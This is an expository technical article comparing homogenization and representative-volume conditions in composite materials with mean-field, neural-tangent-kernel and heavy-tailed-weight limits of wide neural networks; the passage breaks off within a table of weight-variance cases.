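# Scale separation and homogenization as preconditions for continuum descriptions of neural networks

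## What a continuum description requires

A continuum description treats a body as if its material filled space smoothly, with a density and a stiffness at every point. No real material is smooth up close. Steel consists of crystal grains, concrete consists of stones and pores in cement paste, and a kilogram of iron holds about 10²⁵ atoms. Engineers can still use a beam's dimensions, its load and one number for the stiffness of its material to calculate how far it will sag. A neural network also consists of many small parts, such as the billions of adjustable numbers in a large language model. It would be convenient to predict its behavior from a few averages too. Whether this is possible depends on conditions that are easiest to see in materials.

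### From grains to a beam

The microstructure of a material is the arrangement of its grains, fibers or pores. If the grains in a steel beam measure 20 micrometers, a cube one millimeter on a side holds 50 × 50 × 50 = 125,000 of them. If the stiffness of individual grains varied independently by 30%, and the cube's stiffness were their mean, stiffness would typically differ by about 0.1% from one cube to the next. If the beam is 200 millimeters deep, the cube is also small enough that the load hardly changes across it. An engineer can therefore treat the cube as a point with its own stiffness and ignore the individual grains.

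The representative volume element (RVE) is the smallest sample whose measured property matches that of the whole within a stated error. Homogenization replaces a finely varying medium with a uniform one that has the same large-scale behavior. The stiffness of the RVE is an effective property, the constant that describes this uniform medium. In the standard mathematical setting, the stiffness oscillates in space with a short period ε, and the proof shows that as ε goes to zero, the solutions approach those of an equation with a constant stiffness.

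That constant may differ from the plain mean. For example, a block might have alternating layers of equal thickness, with stiffnesses of 1 and 100. A pull along the layers stretches them all equally, so the forces add up and the effective stiffness is the mean, 50.5. A pull across the layers puts the same force on each one, so the stretches add up. The quantity that averages is then the stretch per unit of force, (1/1 + 1/100)/2 = 0.505, and the effective stiffness is 1/0.505, or about 1.98. The same block therefore has two effective stiffnesses that differ by a factor of about 25, so anyone who claims that a system "averages" has to specify which quantity is averaged.

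Kovács (2026), in *Origin of effective non-Fourier heat conduction phenomena in heterogeneous materials*, states the condition on the lengths as

l ≪ L ≪ L_mac

where l is the size of a grain or pore, L the size of the averaging volume and L_mac the size of the structure. This double inequality is what scale separation means. The left half puts enough grains into each average. The right half allows the average to differ from place to place, as the stress in a loaded beam does.

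Kovács also considers some metal foams in which the averaging volume has to be nearly as large as the sample. The temperature difference between the foam's two components then varies within a single averaging volume, and the usual law for the heat passing between them, H(T₁ − T₂), becomes H[(T₁ − T₂) + λ²Δ(T₁ − T₂)]. Here H is a transfer coefficient, λ is a length that can depend on the pore size, and Δ(T₁ − T₂) measures how the temperature difference curves in space. So a continuum equation is still possible when the averaging volume is not much smaller than the sample, at least for smooth temperature fields, but it is more complicated than the usual one.

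The length to compare with is sometimes the distance over which the applied field varies, rather than the size of the structure. *Critical analyses of RVE concepts in local and peridynamic micromechanics of composites* (2024) adds this distance and places it between the size of the body and the range over which inclusions influence one another (six inclusion sizes, for example). When a needle point presses on a large beam, the field varies over a very short distance beneath the needle, so the grains matter again there.

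Kovács assumes a microstructure that repeats periodically, which guarantees an RVE. In a random material, the existence of an RVE has to be checked. *Stochastic elliptic operators defined by non-gaussian random fields with uncertain spectrum* (2021) gives a test based on how much the effective stiffness fluctuates between random samples. If the fluctuations are small enough, the scales are separated and the sample is an RVE; otherwise it is not. This test compares samples instead of measuring lengths, so it carries over to networks more easily than the inequality does.

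### A gap, an average and an observable

A continuum description needs a gap between scales, terms that average, and an observable that depends on the average. Any one of these conditions can fail while the other two hold, though people often treat them as a single condition. In the engineering literature, *A Nonlinear Finite Element Heterogeneous Multiscale Method* (2019) lists the first two, a gap in lengths and the existence of a statistically representative sample, as separate assumptions.

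A gap between scales does not guarantee that averaging will work. The grains in a casting can be tiny compared with the casting and still share a fault from the furnace, in which case sampling more grains does not average the fault away. Averaging can also work without any length scale. An opinion poll of 1,000 people gives a decent estimate without measuring how far apart the respondents live. Whether an average is enough also depends on the observable. The sag of a beam depends on its mean stiffness, while its breaking load may depend on its single worst flaw.

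### How fast errors cancel

The sum of N independent terms, each with mean μ and standard deviation σ, has mean Nμ and standard deviation σ√N, because the variances add. Its relative error is therefore σ/(μ√N). If σ equals μ, the relative error is 10% for a hundred terms and 1% for ten thousand.

This formula depends heavily on the terms being independent. If each pair of terms has a correlation of just 0.01, the variance of their mean is σ²(0.01 + 0.99/N), and the error never drops below a tenth of σ, however large N is.

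Many sums in a neural network have terms of both signs and a mean near zero, where a relative error makes little sense. What theory can still predict is the spread: under the right conditions the sum follows a bell curve whose width depends on the average squared term. Nguyen and Hoang (2025), in *Total variation bounds in the Lindeberg central limit theorem*, recall the classical conditions for independent terms of unequal size. Write σₖ² for the variance of term k and b² for the total variance. Feller's condition is

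max σₖ² / b² → 0 as the number of terms grows.

Each term's share of the variance must shrink to zero as the number of terms grows. If one term always accounted for half of the variance, its distribution would still affect the distribution of the sum, however many small terms were added.

Feller's condition alone is not quite enough to guarantee the bell curve. Suppose each of 10,000 terms is zero except for a 1 in 10,000 chance of being +100 or −100. Every term has variance 1, which is one ten-thousandth of the total. Yet most draws have at most one nonzero term, and when there is one, it makes up the whole sum. Lindeberg's condition is stronger and excludes such cases. It requires that, for any fixed fraction of b, the share of the variance from outcomes larger than that fraction vanishes. In the example, b is 100 and all of the variance comes from outcomes of that size. Lindeberg's condition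 implies Feller's and suffices for the bell curve, and where Feller's condition holds, Lindeberg's is also necessary, as Nguyen and Hoang note. *An isometric study of the Lindeberg-Feller CLT via Stein's method* (2011) quantifies the difference with an index that equals zero exactly when Lindeberg's condition holds.

An observable is self-averaging if its relative variance between random samples goes to zero as the samples grow, so that one large sample is representative of the others. *Lack of Self-Averaging in Critical Disordered Systems* (Wiseman and Domany, 1995) repeats Robert Brout's argument for why this should be common. If we divide a large sample into n blocks, each much larger than the correlation length (the distance over which one part of the material still influences another), the blocks are nearly independent. The value for the whole sample is the mean over these blocks, so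 its variance falls as 1/n.

The argument breaks down at a critical point, such as the temperature at which a magnet loses its magnetization, because there the correlation length grows to the size of the sample and no independent blocks remain. Wiseman and Domany simulated a square lattice of small magnets with couplings of two strengths, assigned at random. Far from the critical point every quantity they examined was self-averaging, with a variance that fell in proportion to the number of sites. At the critical point the energy still averaged, only more slowly, while the relative variance of the magnetization did not appear to go to zero at all. One model at one temperature thus gave opposite answers for two observables. (For systems of this kind, physicists developed renormalization, a repeated coarse-graining that does not rely on a gap between scales.)

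### When one term outweighs the rest

Feller's condition concerns a whole sequence of ever longer sums. For one given list of numbers x₁, …, x_N, two simpler measures are useful. The dominance share is the largest squared term divided by the sum of all squared terms:

D = max xₖ² / Σ xₖ²

Averaging needs D to be near zero. The participation ratio is the squared sum of squares divided by the sum of fourth powers:

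P = (Σ xₖ²)² / Σ xₖ⁴

P measures how many terms effectively contribute. It is common in the physics of waves in disordered media, where *Localization in tight-binding models with power-law distributed couplings* (2026) uses it to measure how many lattice sites a wave occupies. P equals 1 for a wave on a single site and N for a wave with the same amplitude on all N sites. For a sine wave in one dimension, P is 2N/3.

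If a list has 10,000 terms of size 1 and one term of size 1,000, the squares sum to 10,000 + 1,000,000 = 1,010,000, so D = 1,000,000/1,010,000, or about 99%. The fourth powers sum to 10¹² + 10⁴, which gives P ≈ 1.02, so by either measure the list behaves like a single term.

The dominance share in the example applies to a sum whose terms have random signs. The 10,000 small terms then mostly cancel, typically leaving about ±100, so the large term decides the result. The dominance share also applies to the length of a vector, which depends on the squares of its components. It does not measure the large term's share of a plain total. If all the terms are positive, the sum is 11,000 and the large term supplies only an eleventh of it.

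The participation ratio P always lies between 1/D and 1/D², where D is the dominance share, so D goes to zero exactly when P grows without limit. At moderate values, D only loosely determines P. When D is 10%, for example, P can be anywhere from 10 to nearly 100.

### The parts of a neural network

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Each neuron multiplies its inputs by weights, adds up the products and applies a fixed nonlinear function to the sum. The result is the neuron's activation. Neurons that process the same inputs in parallel form a layer. The width of the network is the number of neurons in a layer, and its depth is the number of layers. Training starts from random weights and changes them in small steps to lower the loss, which measures how far the outputs are from their targets. Training runs that start from different random weights end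 with different weights.

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next one. Nearly all large language models are transformers, which keep a vector of numbers, often several thousand, called the residual stream, for each token in the text. Each layer takes this vector as input and adds its output to it, so the final vector is the initial one plus the sum of all the layers' outputs. A channel is one position in the vector, the same across all layers and tokens. An attention head moves information between tokens by forming, for each token, a weighted average over that token and the ones before it, with weights that sum to one.

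Before a layer uses the residual stream, a normalization step rescales the vector to a standard size, so one huge entry makes all the others shrink. If the 10,001 numbers in the example above were the entries of such a vector, dividing by their root mean square of about 10 would reduce the large entry to about 100 and the others to about 0.1.

A language model's loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual next token, averaged over many tokens. Perplexity is the exponential of that loss, and lower is better. A loss of 2.3 corresponds to a perplexity of about 10, which is the uncertainty of a choice among ten equally likely tokens.

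### What counts as scale in a network

A network contains many sums, over the inputs of a neuron, over layers and over tokens, but it has no built-in measure of distance. In steel, the material determines which grains are neighbors, and the ratio L/l can be measured. The neurons in an ordinary layer have no such order, because swapping two of them, together with their incoming and outgoing weights, leaves the function that the network computes unchanged. Layers and tokens are ordered, but an attention head can connect the first token of a text with the last in a single step, so position in the text is a poor substitute for distance. The researcher therefore has to choose how to define both "volume" and "scale".

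A count usually replaces the length, and the small ratio is one over that count. The count might be the width, with a layer as the averaging volume and the neuron as the grain. It might also be the depth, with each layer as a short step in time, the number of tokens in a text, or the number of training runs, with each network as one sample. The eigenvalues of a matrix might also replace the length, since they rank directions by how much variation each accounts for.

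These choices can give different results. A vector with 10,000 equal entries has a participation ratio of 10,000, but rotating the axes until one of them points along the vector reduces the ratio to 1 without changing the vector itself. Eigenvalues avoid this ambiguity because they do not change under rotation. *Prediction horizon shapes representations in predictive learning* (2025) applies the participation ratio in this way to a network's activations and weight matrices. A low value means that a few directions dominate, but not necessarily that any single neuron or weight is large.

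Sampling raises a further difficulty, since an experimenter who measures activations picks some inputs and some neurons, and both picks affect the result. Chun, Canatar and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples*, show that for large samples, and under assumptions about the uniformity of the data, the usual estimate P̂ of a true participation ratio P follows roughly

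1/P̂ ≈ 1/(number of inputs) + 1/(number of neurons) + 1/P

If the true value is 1,000, a sample of 200 inputs and 1,000 neurons would yield an estimate of about 143. Treating that estimate as a property of the network would greatly understate how many directions matter. Chun and colleagues derive a correction and test it on brain recordings and on the activations of a large language model. In the language of materials, a sample of activations has to be representative in both its inputs and its neurons.

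Self-averaging carries over more directly. For a recurrent network, whose neurons feed back into each other, *Statistics of correlations in nonlinear recurrent neural networks* (2025) uses it to replace a sum over the neurons of one network with an average over random weights. This step is valid when the weights are random and of comparable size. Training does not guarantee these conditions, and some trained language models contain a "super weight", a single weight among billions whose removal destroys their ability to generate text.

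## Why a composite's stiffness averages and its strength does not

The simplest composite is a bar of thin layers, glued together like a stack of coins and pulled at both ends. A few lines of algebra give both its stiffness and its strength, which depend on the layers in very different ways.

### The stiffness of a layered bar

Suppose the bar has N layers of equal thickness and layer k has stiffness Eₖ. Stiffness here means stress (force per unit area) divided by strain (stretch as a fraction of length). As in the block pulled across its layers, every layer carries the same stress s and the stretches add up. The strain of the bar is therefore the mean of the layer strains s/Eₖ, and dividing s by it gives the effective stiffness:

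E_eff = 1 / [(1/N) Σ 1/Eₖ]

When a layered composite is pulled perpendicular to its layers, its stiffness is the harmonic mean of the layers' stiffnesses. If half the material has a stiffness of 1 GPa and half 10 GPa, the composite's stiffness is 1/0.55 = 1.82 GPa, about a third of the plain mean of 5.5 GPa. The soft layers account for 91% of the stretch, so making the stiff layers perfectly rigid would raise the composite's stiffness only to 2 GPa.

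Engineers call 1/E the compliance. If each layer is soft or stiff with equal probability, independently of the others, its compliance is 1 or 0.1 per GPa, with a mean of 0.55 and a standard deviation of 0.45. The bar's compliance is self-averaging because its relative scatter for N layers is 0.45/(0.55√N), which falls from about 8% with 100 layers to 0.8% with 10,000.

This result also depends on the modest ratio of 10 between the two stiffnesses, because a single layer can dominate even the stiffness if it is soft enough. In a bar of 10,000 layers, the compliances add up to about 5,500 per GPa, of which each soft layer contributes 1. A layer of soft rubber with a stiffness of 0.001 GPa would contribute 1,000 in place of the layer it replaced, and would account for about 15% of the total stretch. A gel ten times softer still would account for about 65%.

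### The two-scale expansion

In a structure, the load usually varies from place to place. If a force f(x) acts along the layered bar, the displacement u(x) obeys

−d/dx [E(x/ε) du/dx] = f(x)

where E(y) repeats with period 1 and ε is the thickness of one repeating unit relative to the length of the bar. When ε is small, the coefficient varies so rapidly that a direct numerical solution needs a very fine grid. The two-scale expansion avoids this by treating the position x along the bar and the position y = x/ε within a repeating unit as separate variables:

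u = u₀(x, y) + ε u₁(x, y) + ε² u₂(x, y) + …

Each derivative now has two parts, ∂/∂x + (1/ε) ∂/∂y. Substituting the expansion into the equation and collecting the powers of ε gives three useful results:

- At order 1/ε², u₀ cannot depend on y, so the leading part of the displacement is smooth.
- At order 1/ε, the stress s = E(y)(du₀/dx + ∂u₁/∂y) has the same value throughout a repeating unit. Dividing by E(y) and averaging over the unit removes u₁, because a periodic function has zero average slope. This leaves du₀/dx = s⟨1/E⟩, where ⟨ ⟩ is the average over the unit.
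- At order 1, averaging over the unit gives −ds/dx = f.

Together they yield an equation with a constant coefficient:

−E_eff d²u₀/dx² = f, with E_eff = 1/⟨1/E⟩

This again gives the harmonic mean, now for any smooth load. In two or three dimensions, the same steps lead to an equation for u₁ on a single repeating unit, which engineers usually solve numerically. The result is then generally not the harmonic mean, because the load can pass around a soft region.

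The displacement becomes smooth as ε goes to zero, but the strain does not. The slope of the correction εu₁ stays large even as the correction itself shrinks, because the correction varies over a distance of only ε. The strain at a point remains s/E(y), which is ten times larger in a soft layer than in a stiff one, however thin the layers are. The homogenized equation therefore predicts how far the bar stretches, but not the strain inside each layer.

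*A surrogate model for computational homogenization of elastostatics at finite strain* (Nguyen-Thanh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2019) also splits the deformation of an RVE into a uniform part and a fluctuation. It connects the two scales with the Hill–Mandel condition, which requires the average work done inside the RVE to equal the work calculated from the average stress and strain. This gets the energy right, but because energy is an average over the RVE, the condition does not determine the height of the local stress peaks, where damage usually starts.

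### How large a representative sample has to be

Most real composites are random, so an engineer has to decide how much of the material to test or simulate. Rodney Hill's classic 1963 definition of a representative volume element (RVE) says the sample should be "entirely typical of the whole mixture on average" and contain enough inclusions that its measured properties do not depend on how the load acts on its surface, provided the load is uniform on the large scale. The definition does not specify how large the sample must be.

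Drugan and Willis (1996), in *A micromechanics-based nonlocal constitutive equation and estimates of representative volume element size*, looked for the smallest volume in which a constant stiffness describes the mean response accurately enough. Drugan (2003) recounts in *Two exact micromechanics-based nonlocal constitutive equations for random linear elastic composite materials* that they averaged stress and strain over all possible arrangements of an infinite random composite and derived a correction that depends on how quickly the strain changes from place to place. A constant stiffness is accurate enough where this correction is negligible. The correction, like the extra term that Kovács found for metal foams, concerns the right half of the inequality l ≪ L ≪ L_mac.

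The resulting volumes are surprisingly small. In a disordered fiber composite, for example, they are only a few fibers across. Kanit, Forest and colleagues (2003), in *Determination of the size of the representative volume element for random composites*, point out that Drugan and Willis left out the statistical fluctuations between finite samples. The measured stiffness of a single piece with only a few fibers in it can still be far from the mean.

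Kanit and colleagues measured those fluctuations. They scattered random points in space and assigned every location to its nearest point, which divided the space into polyhedral grains. Each grain had a 70% chance of being hard, with a stiffness of 2,500 MPa, and was otherwise soft, with a stiffness of 25 MPa. They then computed the properties of many random samples, from 2,500 samples of about 6 grains each to about a dozen samples of 8,000 grains. The shear modulus, which measures resistance to a change of shape, was 433 MPa for large samples. This is between the harmonic mean of 27 MPa and the plain mean of 676 MPa, as expected when the load can go around soft grains.

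The variance of a property Z between samples of volume V followed a power law:

D²(V) = P(1 − P)(Z₁ − Z₂)² · (A₃/V)^α

Here P is the fraction of hard material, Z₁ and Z₂ are the values of the property in the two materials, and V is measured in grains. The factor in front of the power is the variance between single points. A₃, the integral range, is roughly the volume that counts as one independent sample. For a quantity that simply adds up, such as the amount of hard material, α is 1. The relative error of the mean over n samples, taken as two standard errors, is then

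e = 2D(V) / (Z√n)

with Z now standing for the mean of the property. Setting e to 1% and n to 10 and solving for V gives the size of the RVE. The values below are for periodic boundary conditions, in which opposite faces of the sample match. For both heat conduction and stiffness, the hard or highly conducting material has 100 times the value of the other one.

| Property | A₃ (grains) | α | Grains per sample |
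|---|---|---|---|
| Fraction of hard material | 1.18 | 1 | 2,000 |
| Thermal conductivity | 2.62 | 1.03 | 5,504 |
| Bulk modulus (resistance to compression) | 1.02 | 0.78 | 13,340 |
| Shear modulus | 1.32 | 0.76 | 71,253 |

So the same material needs 36 times as many grains for its shear modulus as for its composition. Much of the difference comes from the exponent. With α = 1 and the same A₃, the formula would give only about 5,400 grains for the shear modulus. Kanit and colleagues conclude that a material has no single RVE size. The size depends on the property, the contrast between the two materials, their proportions, the accepted error and the number of samples.

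The large values in the table are extrapolations, since the biggest elastic simulation had about 8,000 grains. Kanit and colleagues also repeated the elastic calculations with a contrast of 1,000 and concluded that a higher contrast calls for a larger RVE. With their fitted constants for that contrast, the formula gives about 28,000 grains for the bulk modulus, more than before, which is consistent with their conclusion. But it gives about 40,000 for the shear modulus, fewer than before, because the fitted exponent rises to 0.86. It is probably safer to treat these sizes as orders of magnitude.

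Many small samples can replace a few large ones. About 1,300 samples of 125 grains each would also determine the shear modulus to within 1%, with fewer grains in total than ten samples of 71,253. But samples that are too small give biased results. They come out too stiff if the simulation forces the surface to deform uniformly, and too soft if it applies a uniform stress. Averaging over more samples does not remove this bias, so small samples can still fail Hill's second requirement. With periodic boundaries the bias was negligible above about 15 grains, but with the uniform conditions the elastic moduli required samples of more than 1,000 grains.

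### The weakest link

When the layered bar is pulled, all its layers carry the same stress, so it breaks as soon as its weakest layer does. If each layer independently survives stress s with probability G(s), a bar of N layers survives with probability G(s)ᴺ.

Engineers often describe the strength of brittle materials with a Weibull distribution, for which

G(s) = exp[−(s/s₀)ᵐ]

The constant s₀ sets the typical strength of a layer. The Weibull modulus m describes the scatter, and a larger m means that the layers are more alike. For the whole bar,

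G(s)ᴺ = exp[−N(s/s₀)ᵐ] = exp[−(s/(s₀N^(−1/m)))ᵐ]

This is the same distribution with s₀ multiplied by N^(−1/m). With m = 10 and 1,000 times more layers, the factor is 1000^(−0.1), or about 0.50, so the longer bar is about half as strong. This is because about one layer in 1,000 breaks at half of s₀, and a bar of 1,000 layers contains about one such layer.

The scatter in strength does not shrink either. Since m stays the same, the relative standard deviation of the strength is about 12% for both a single layer and a bar of 10,000 layers. The strength is therefore not self-averaging, although the compliance of the same bar varies by only 0.8%.

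Cutting the weakest layer out of the 10,000-layer bar and gluing the rest back together would change the total stretch under a given load by at most 0.02%. But it would raise the strength to that of the second-weakest layer, which is 10% higher on average when m = 10. The layers are equally thin compared with the bar in both cases, so scale separation depends on the observable as well as the system.

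Some extremes converge as a system grows, but to the edge of the distribution rather than its mean. If each layer breaks at either 50 or 100 MPa with equal probability, almost every long bar breaks at 50 MPa. The mean strength of 75 MPa does not predict this, and neither does any other average that weights strong and weak layers equally.

Strength also depends on how the parts share the load. Suppose N fibers with the same Weibull distribution hang side by side, and whenever one breaks, the survivors share its load equally. When each surviving fiber carries stress s, the expected fraction of survivors is exp[−(s/s₀)ᵐ], so the load per original fiber is s · exp[−(s/s₀)ᵐ]. Its maximum is s₀(me)^(−1/m), where e is 2.718…, which is 0.72 s₀ for m = 10. The actual fraction of survivors approaches the expected one as N grows, so the strength of a large bundle is a predictable average over its fibers,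 whereas a chain is only as strong as its weakest link. Most solids lie between these two cases, because a broken grain passes much of its load to its neighbors and makes them more likely to break next.

### Softening and localized damage

If a testing machine controls how far concrete is stretched, the concrete can stay intact past its peak load and carry less load as the stretch increases. Engineers call this softening. In *Representative volume*, Gitman, Askes and Sluys (2007) examined samples before and after the peak and concluded that a representative volume element (RVE) exists for elastic materials but may not exist for softening ones.

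In *Multiscale modelling and representative volumes*, Gitman, Askes and Sluys simulated tension tests on a material with stone-like inclusions in a matrix and a thin transition zone around each inclusion. They ran 60 tests, using three densities of inclusions, four sample sizes from 10 to 25 mm and five random arrangements of each. While the material was elastic, the mean stiffness and its scatter hardly changed with sample size, and they could determine a representative volume element (RVE). After the peak, the load fell more steeply with each increase in sample size.

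The scatter of that slope between arrangements converged well even as the mean slope drifted. An RVE test that measures only fluctuations between samples, like the one in *Stochastic elliptic operators*, can miss this kind of drift, because samples of the same size can give similar values that are still wrong for a larger body.

When a bar is stretched past its peak load, further damage concentrates in a narrow band, and the rest of the bar relaxes as the load falls. Suppose a concrete bar has a stiffness of 30 GPa and a peak stress of 3 MPa, so its strain at the peak is 0.0001. Suppose also that the load reaches zero once the crack has opened by 0.05 mm. In a bar 100 mm long, that opening is an average strain of 0.0005, so the load falls gradually as the strain rises from 0.0001. In a bar 500 mm long, the same opening is an average strain of 0.0001, so the load falls to zero with no further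 increase in average strain. Dividing the same crack opening by different bar lengths therefore gives a different "material law" for each length.

Simulations of softening can depend on the size of the numerical grid, so Gitman and colleagues used a damage model designed to exclude that dependence. They also simulated a larger bar with a slightly narrowed middle, taking the material response at each point from a small sample of either 10 or 25 mm. The choice of sample size made practically no difference in the elastic range, but the bar's response in the softening range was extremely sensitive to it.

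Nguyen, Lloberas Valls and colleagues (2010), in *On the existence of representative volumes for softening quasi-brittle materials*, propose averaging over the failure zone instead of the whole sample. For the concrete bar, the averaged law would no longer depend on length, because the crack opens by 0.05 mm whether the bar is 100 or 500 mm long. The law would describe a single damaged band, and the engineer would still have to work out where in the structure that band will form.

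## Very wide networks and the average over neurons

The output of a layer is a sum over its neurons, much as the stretch of a layered bar is a sum over its layers. If that sum behaves like an average, a network with 10,000 neurons should do nearly the same thing as one with 20,000. In 2018 several groups of mathematicians proved this for a simple kind of network, even during training. Their proofs need strong assumptions, one of which rules out dominant neurons from the start.

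### From a list of neurons to a distribution

Mei, Montanari and Nguyen (2018), in *A Mean Field View of the Landscape of Two-Layer Neural Networks*, study a network with one layer of N neurons between input and output. They write its output as

ŷ(x) = (1/N) Σ σ(x; θᵢ)

where x is the input, σ(x; θᵢ) is the contribution of neuron i, and θᵢ lists the D adjustable numbers that belong to this neuron, such as its incoming weights.

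The order of the neurons does not affect a mean, so the output depends only on how many neurons have which parameters. Each neuron is a point in a D-dimensional space of possible parameters, and Mei and colleagues compare the network to a gas of N particles in that space. As N grows, a smooth density ρ(θ) can replace the list of points. This density is defined over the parameter space rather than over positions in the layer.

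Training moves the points. If the loss is the squared error, a training step of size s changes neuron i on average by

Δθᵢ = −2s ∇Ψ(θᵢ), with Ψ(θ) = V(θ) + (1/N) Σⱼ U(θ, θⱼ)

The function V is low where a neuron's output matches the target. U(θ, θⱼ) is high when a neuron with parameters θ would respond to inputs in the same way as neuron j. Each neuron therefore moves toward parameters that fit the target and away from those that other neurons already cover. Each neuron supplies only one of the N terms in the second part, so with 10,000 neurons, replacing one hardly changes the forces on the rest. In the mean-field limit, as N goes to infinity, the other neurons affect each neuron only through their average.

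For many neurons and small steps, the density obeys

∂ρ/∂t = 2∇·(ρ∇Ψ), with Ψ(θ) = V(θ) + ∫ U(θ, θ′) ρ(θ′) dθ′

where t is the number of steps times the step size. The equation has the same form as the conservation of mass in a fluid, because neurons move continuously and cannot jump. N no longer appears in it.

Mei and colleagues tested the equation on a network of 800 neurons that had to tell apart two clouds of random points in 40 dimensions. The clouds had the same center but different spreads. By symmetry, only the length of each neuron's weight vector mattered, which reduced the problem to one dimension. The histogram of these lengths closely matched the equation's solution throughout training.

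Three other groups obtained closely related results within weeks: Rotskoff and Vanden-Eijnden (*Trainability and Accuracy of Neural Networks*, 2018), Chizat and Bach (*On the Global Convergence of Gradient Descent for Over-parameterized Models*, 2018), and Sirignano and Spiliopoulos (*Mean Field Analysis of Neural Networks*, 2018). Sirignano and Spiliopoulos showed that the trained neurons become independent of one another as N grows, even though they all train on the same data. The neurons' errors fully cancel only if the neurons are independent in this way.

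### The error at finite width

Real networks have finitely many neurons, so the useful result is a bound on the error. For a training time T and a step size ε, Mei and colleagues prove that the loss of the network differs from that of the continuum by at most

C e^(CT) · √max(1/N, ε) · [√(D + log(N/ε)) + z]

with a probability of at least 1 − e^(−z²). C is a constant that depends on the problem. If the steps are small enough, the error falls roughly as 1/√N, the usual rate for averages. The small ratio is D/N, the number of parameters per neuron divided by the number of neurons. In the test with 800 neurons, D was 40, so the ratio was 0.05.

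The factor e^(CT) is a much bigger problem. Even if C were 1, training ten times as long, from T = 1 to T = 10, would multiply the bound by about 8,100, and offsetting this would take 66 million times as many neurons. Mei and colleagues do not expect a better bound in general, because their assumptions allow cases where training is unstable and small differences grow. The bound is therefore useful mainly where training reaches a good solution quickly. It is a worst case, and actual networks may do far better.

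The proof also assumes that:

- training uses each example only once;
- the neurons start as independent draws from one distribution;
- the forces on the neurons are bounded and vary smoothly with the parameters;
- the contribution σ of a neuron is bounded, whatever its parameters.

The last assumption caps each neuron's contribution to the output at a constant divided by N, so no single neuron can dominate a wide network. An ordinary neuron with an adjustable output weight violates this assumption because its contribution grows in proportion to that weight.

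In a second paper under the same main title, Sirignano and Spiliopoulos (2018) proved a central limit theorem that describes how a finite network fluctuates around the continuum solution and gives the leading correction to the limit.

### A limit in which neurons barely move

Dividing the sum by N is a choice. Many theorists divide by √N instead, which gives a different limit with the same neurons.

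If the terms of the sum have random signs, their total is of order √N, so dividing by √N gives an initial output of order 1. Suppose training then shifts each neuron's term by δ in the direction that improves the output. The shifts add up to Nδ, so the output changes by Nδ/√N = √N·δ. To change the output by 1, each term needs to shift by only 1/√N, which is 0.01 for a network with 10,000 neurons. If we divide by N instead, the output changes by only δ, so each term has to shift by an amount of order 1 however wide the network is.

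The version with √N leads to the neural tangent kernel (NTK) limit, which Arthur Jacot and colleagues described in 2018. Since the parameters barely move, the output is practically a linear function of them. Training then depends only on a table of similarities between inputs, the kernel

K(x, x′) = ∇f(x) · ∇f(x′)

where f is the output of the network and ∇ the gradient with respect to all its parameters. K determines how much a training step on the input x′ changes the output for x. It is a sum over all the parameters, and for a wide network it is nearly the same for every random start and nearly constant during training.

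This is a complete continuum description, and its equations are much easier to solve than the mean-field equation. But it leaves out an important part of learning, the development of new features such as detectors for edges in an image. Roberts and Yaida (2021) point out in *The Principles of Deep Learning Theory* that the hidden layers of such a network keep processing their inputs exactly as they did before training, so the network only learns to combine random features.

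A mean-field limit with feature learning also exists for deep networks. According to *Learning Rate Transfer in Normalized Transformers* (2026), Greg Yang and Edward Hu classified the possible infinite-width limits and identified the maximal update parametrization (μP), the scaling that updates the weights as much as possible without making the network diverge.

The same neurons have two different infinite-width limits, depending on how their outputs and training steps scale with width. Knowing that a network is infinitely wide is therefore not enough to determine its behavior, just as knowing that a block is layered is not enough to determine its stiffness.

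### Depth divided by width

In a deep network, the random errors of each layer pass to the next. Random linear layers make this easy to calculate. Suppose a network has L layers of n neurons and no nonlinear function, and its weights are independent Gaussian numbers with variance 1/n. Each layer multiplies the squared length of the signal by a random factor with mean 1 and variance 2/n. After L layers, the relative variance of the squared length is

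(1 + 2/n)^L − 1 ≈ e^(2L/n) − 1

With 100 layers and a width of 10,000, the relative variance is 0.02, so the squared length typically varies by about 14% between random networks. Reducing the width to 100 raises the relative variance to 6.2, and the squared length in a typical network is then far from the mean. If depth and width are equal and grow together, the relative variance stays near e² − 1, or about 6.4, so the squared length is not self-averaging even as the number of neurons grows without limit.

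Roberts and Yaida find the same ratio, L/n, in a much more general calculation for networks with nonlinear neurons and training. They start from the infinite-width limit in which features stay fixed and add corrections in powers of 1/n. The first correction already brings back some feature learning. The size of successive corrections depends on L/n, which leads to three cases:

- As L/n goes to zero, the neurons stop interacting and the infinite-width limit is a decent description.
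- When L/n is small but not zero, the first correction describes the trained network accurately.
- When L/n is much larger than 1, the network behaves chaotically and differs so much from one random start to the next that no such description exists.

GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 large language model, has 96 layers and a width of 12,288, so L/n is about 0.008, which is comfortably small. Roberts and Yaida derive their results mainly for plain networks without a residual stream, but they also calculate that residual connections, which transformers have, make larger ratios workable. For depth to grow without limit along with width, each layer has to contribute less. They checked their formulas numerically but chose not to print the comparisons.

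A small L/n means that each layer has enough neurons, but it does not show that those neurons contribute comparable amounts. The calculation assumes that they do by starting from independent Gaussian weights.

### Neurons that keep their share at infinite width

The largest of 10,000 Gaussian weights is typically about 4 standard deviations from zero. After division by √N = 100, it contributes about 0.04 to an output of order 1, and this contribution shrinks as the network grows.

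In *Stable behaviour of infinitely wide deep neural networks*, Favaro, Fortini and Peluchetti (2020) draw the weights from stable distributions instead of a Gaussian, which makes large weights much more common. The probability that a weight exceeds x falls as x^(−α), with α between 0 and 2, and the variance is infinite. They prove that the sum over N neurons must be divided by N^(1/α) to have a sensible limit, and that this limit is again a stable distribution rather than a Gaussian. Feller's condition doesn't apply because it requires a finite variance.

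For the Cauchy distribution (α = 1), the mean of 10,000 draws has exactly the same distribution as a single draw, so averaging does not reduce the spread. The largest of 10,000 standard Cauchy weights is typically around 9,000 in absolute value. It therefore contributes about 0.9 to the mean, which is comparable to the typical size of the mean itself. In the limit of infinite width, the dominance share of these weights is more than one half on average.

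Infinite variance is not even necessary. Lee, Ayed and colleagues (2022), in *Deep Neural Networks with Dependent Weights*, give each neuron j its own random variance λⱼ and multiply independent Gaussian numbers by √λⱼ to get the neuron's outgoing weights. They require only that the sum of all the λⱼ in a layer stays finite as the layer grows. Some of the cases they work out for a layer of p neurons are:

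| Variance λⱼ of a neuron's outgoing weights | Output at infinite width | Does the largest weight vanish? |
|---|---|---|
| Always 2/p | Gaussian | Yes |
| Inverse gamma distribution | Gaussian | Yes |
| 1 with probability 2/p, otherwise 0 | Mixture of Gaussians | No |
| Beta distribution | Mixture of Gaussians | No |
| Squared Cauchy numbers, divided by p² | Mixture of Gaussians | No |

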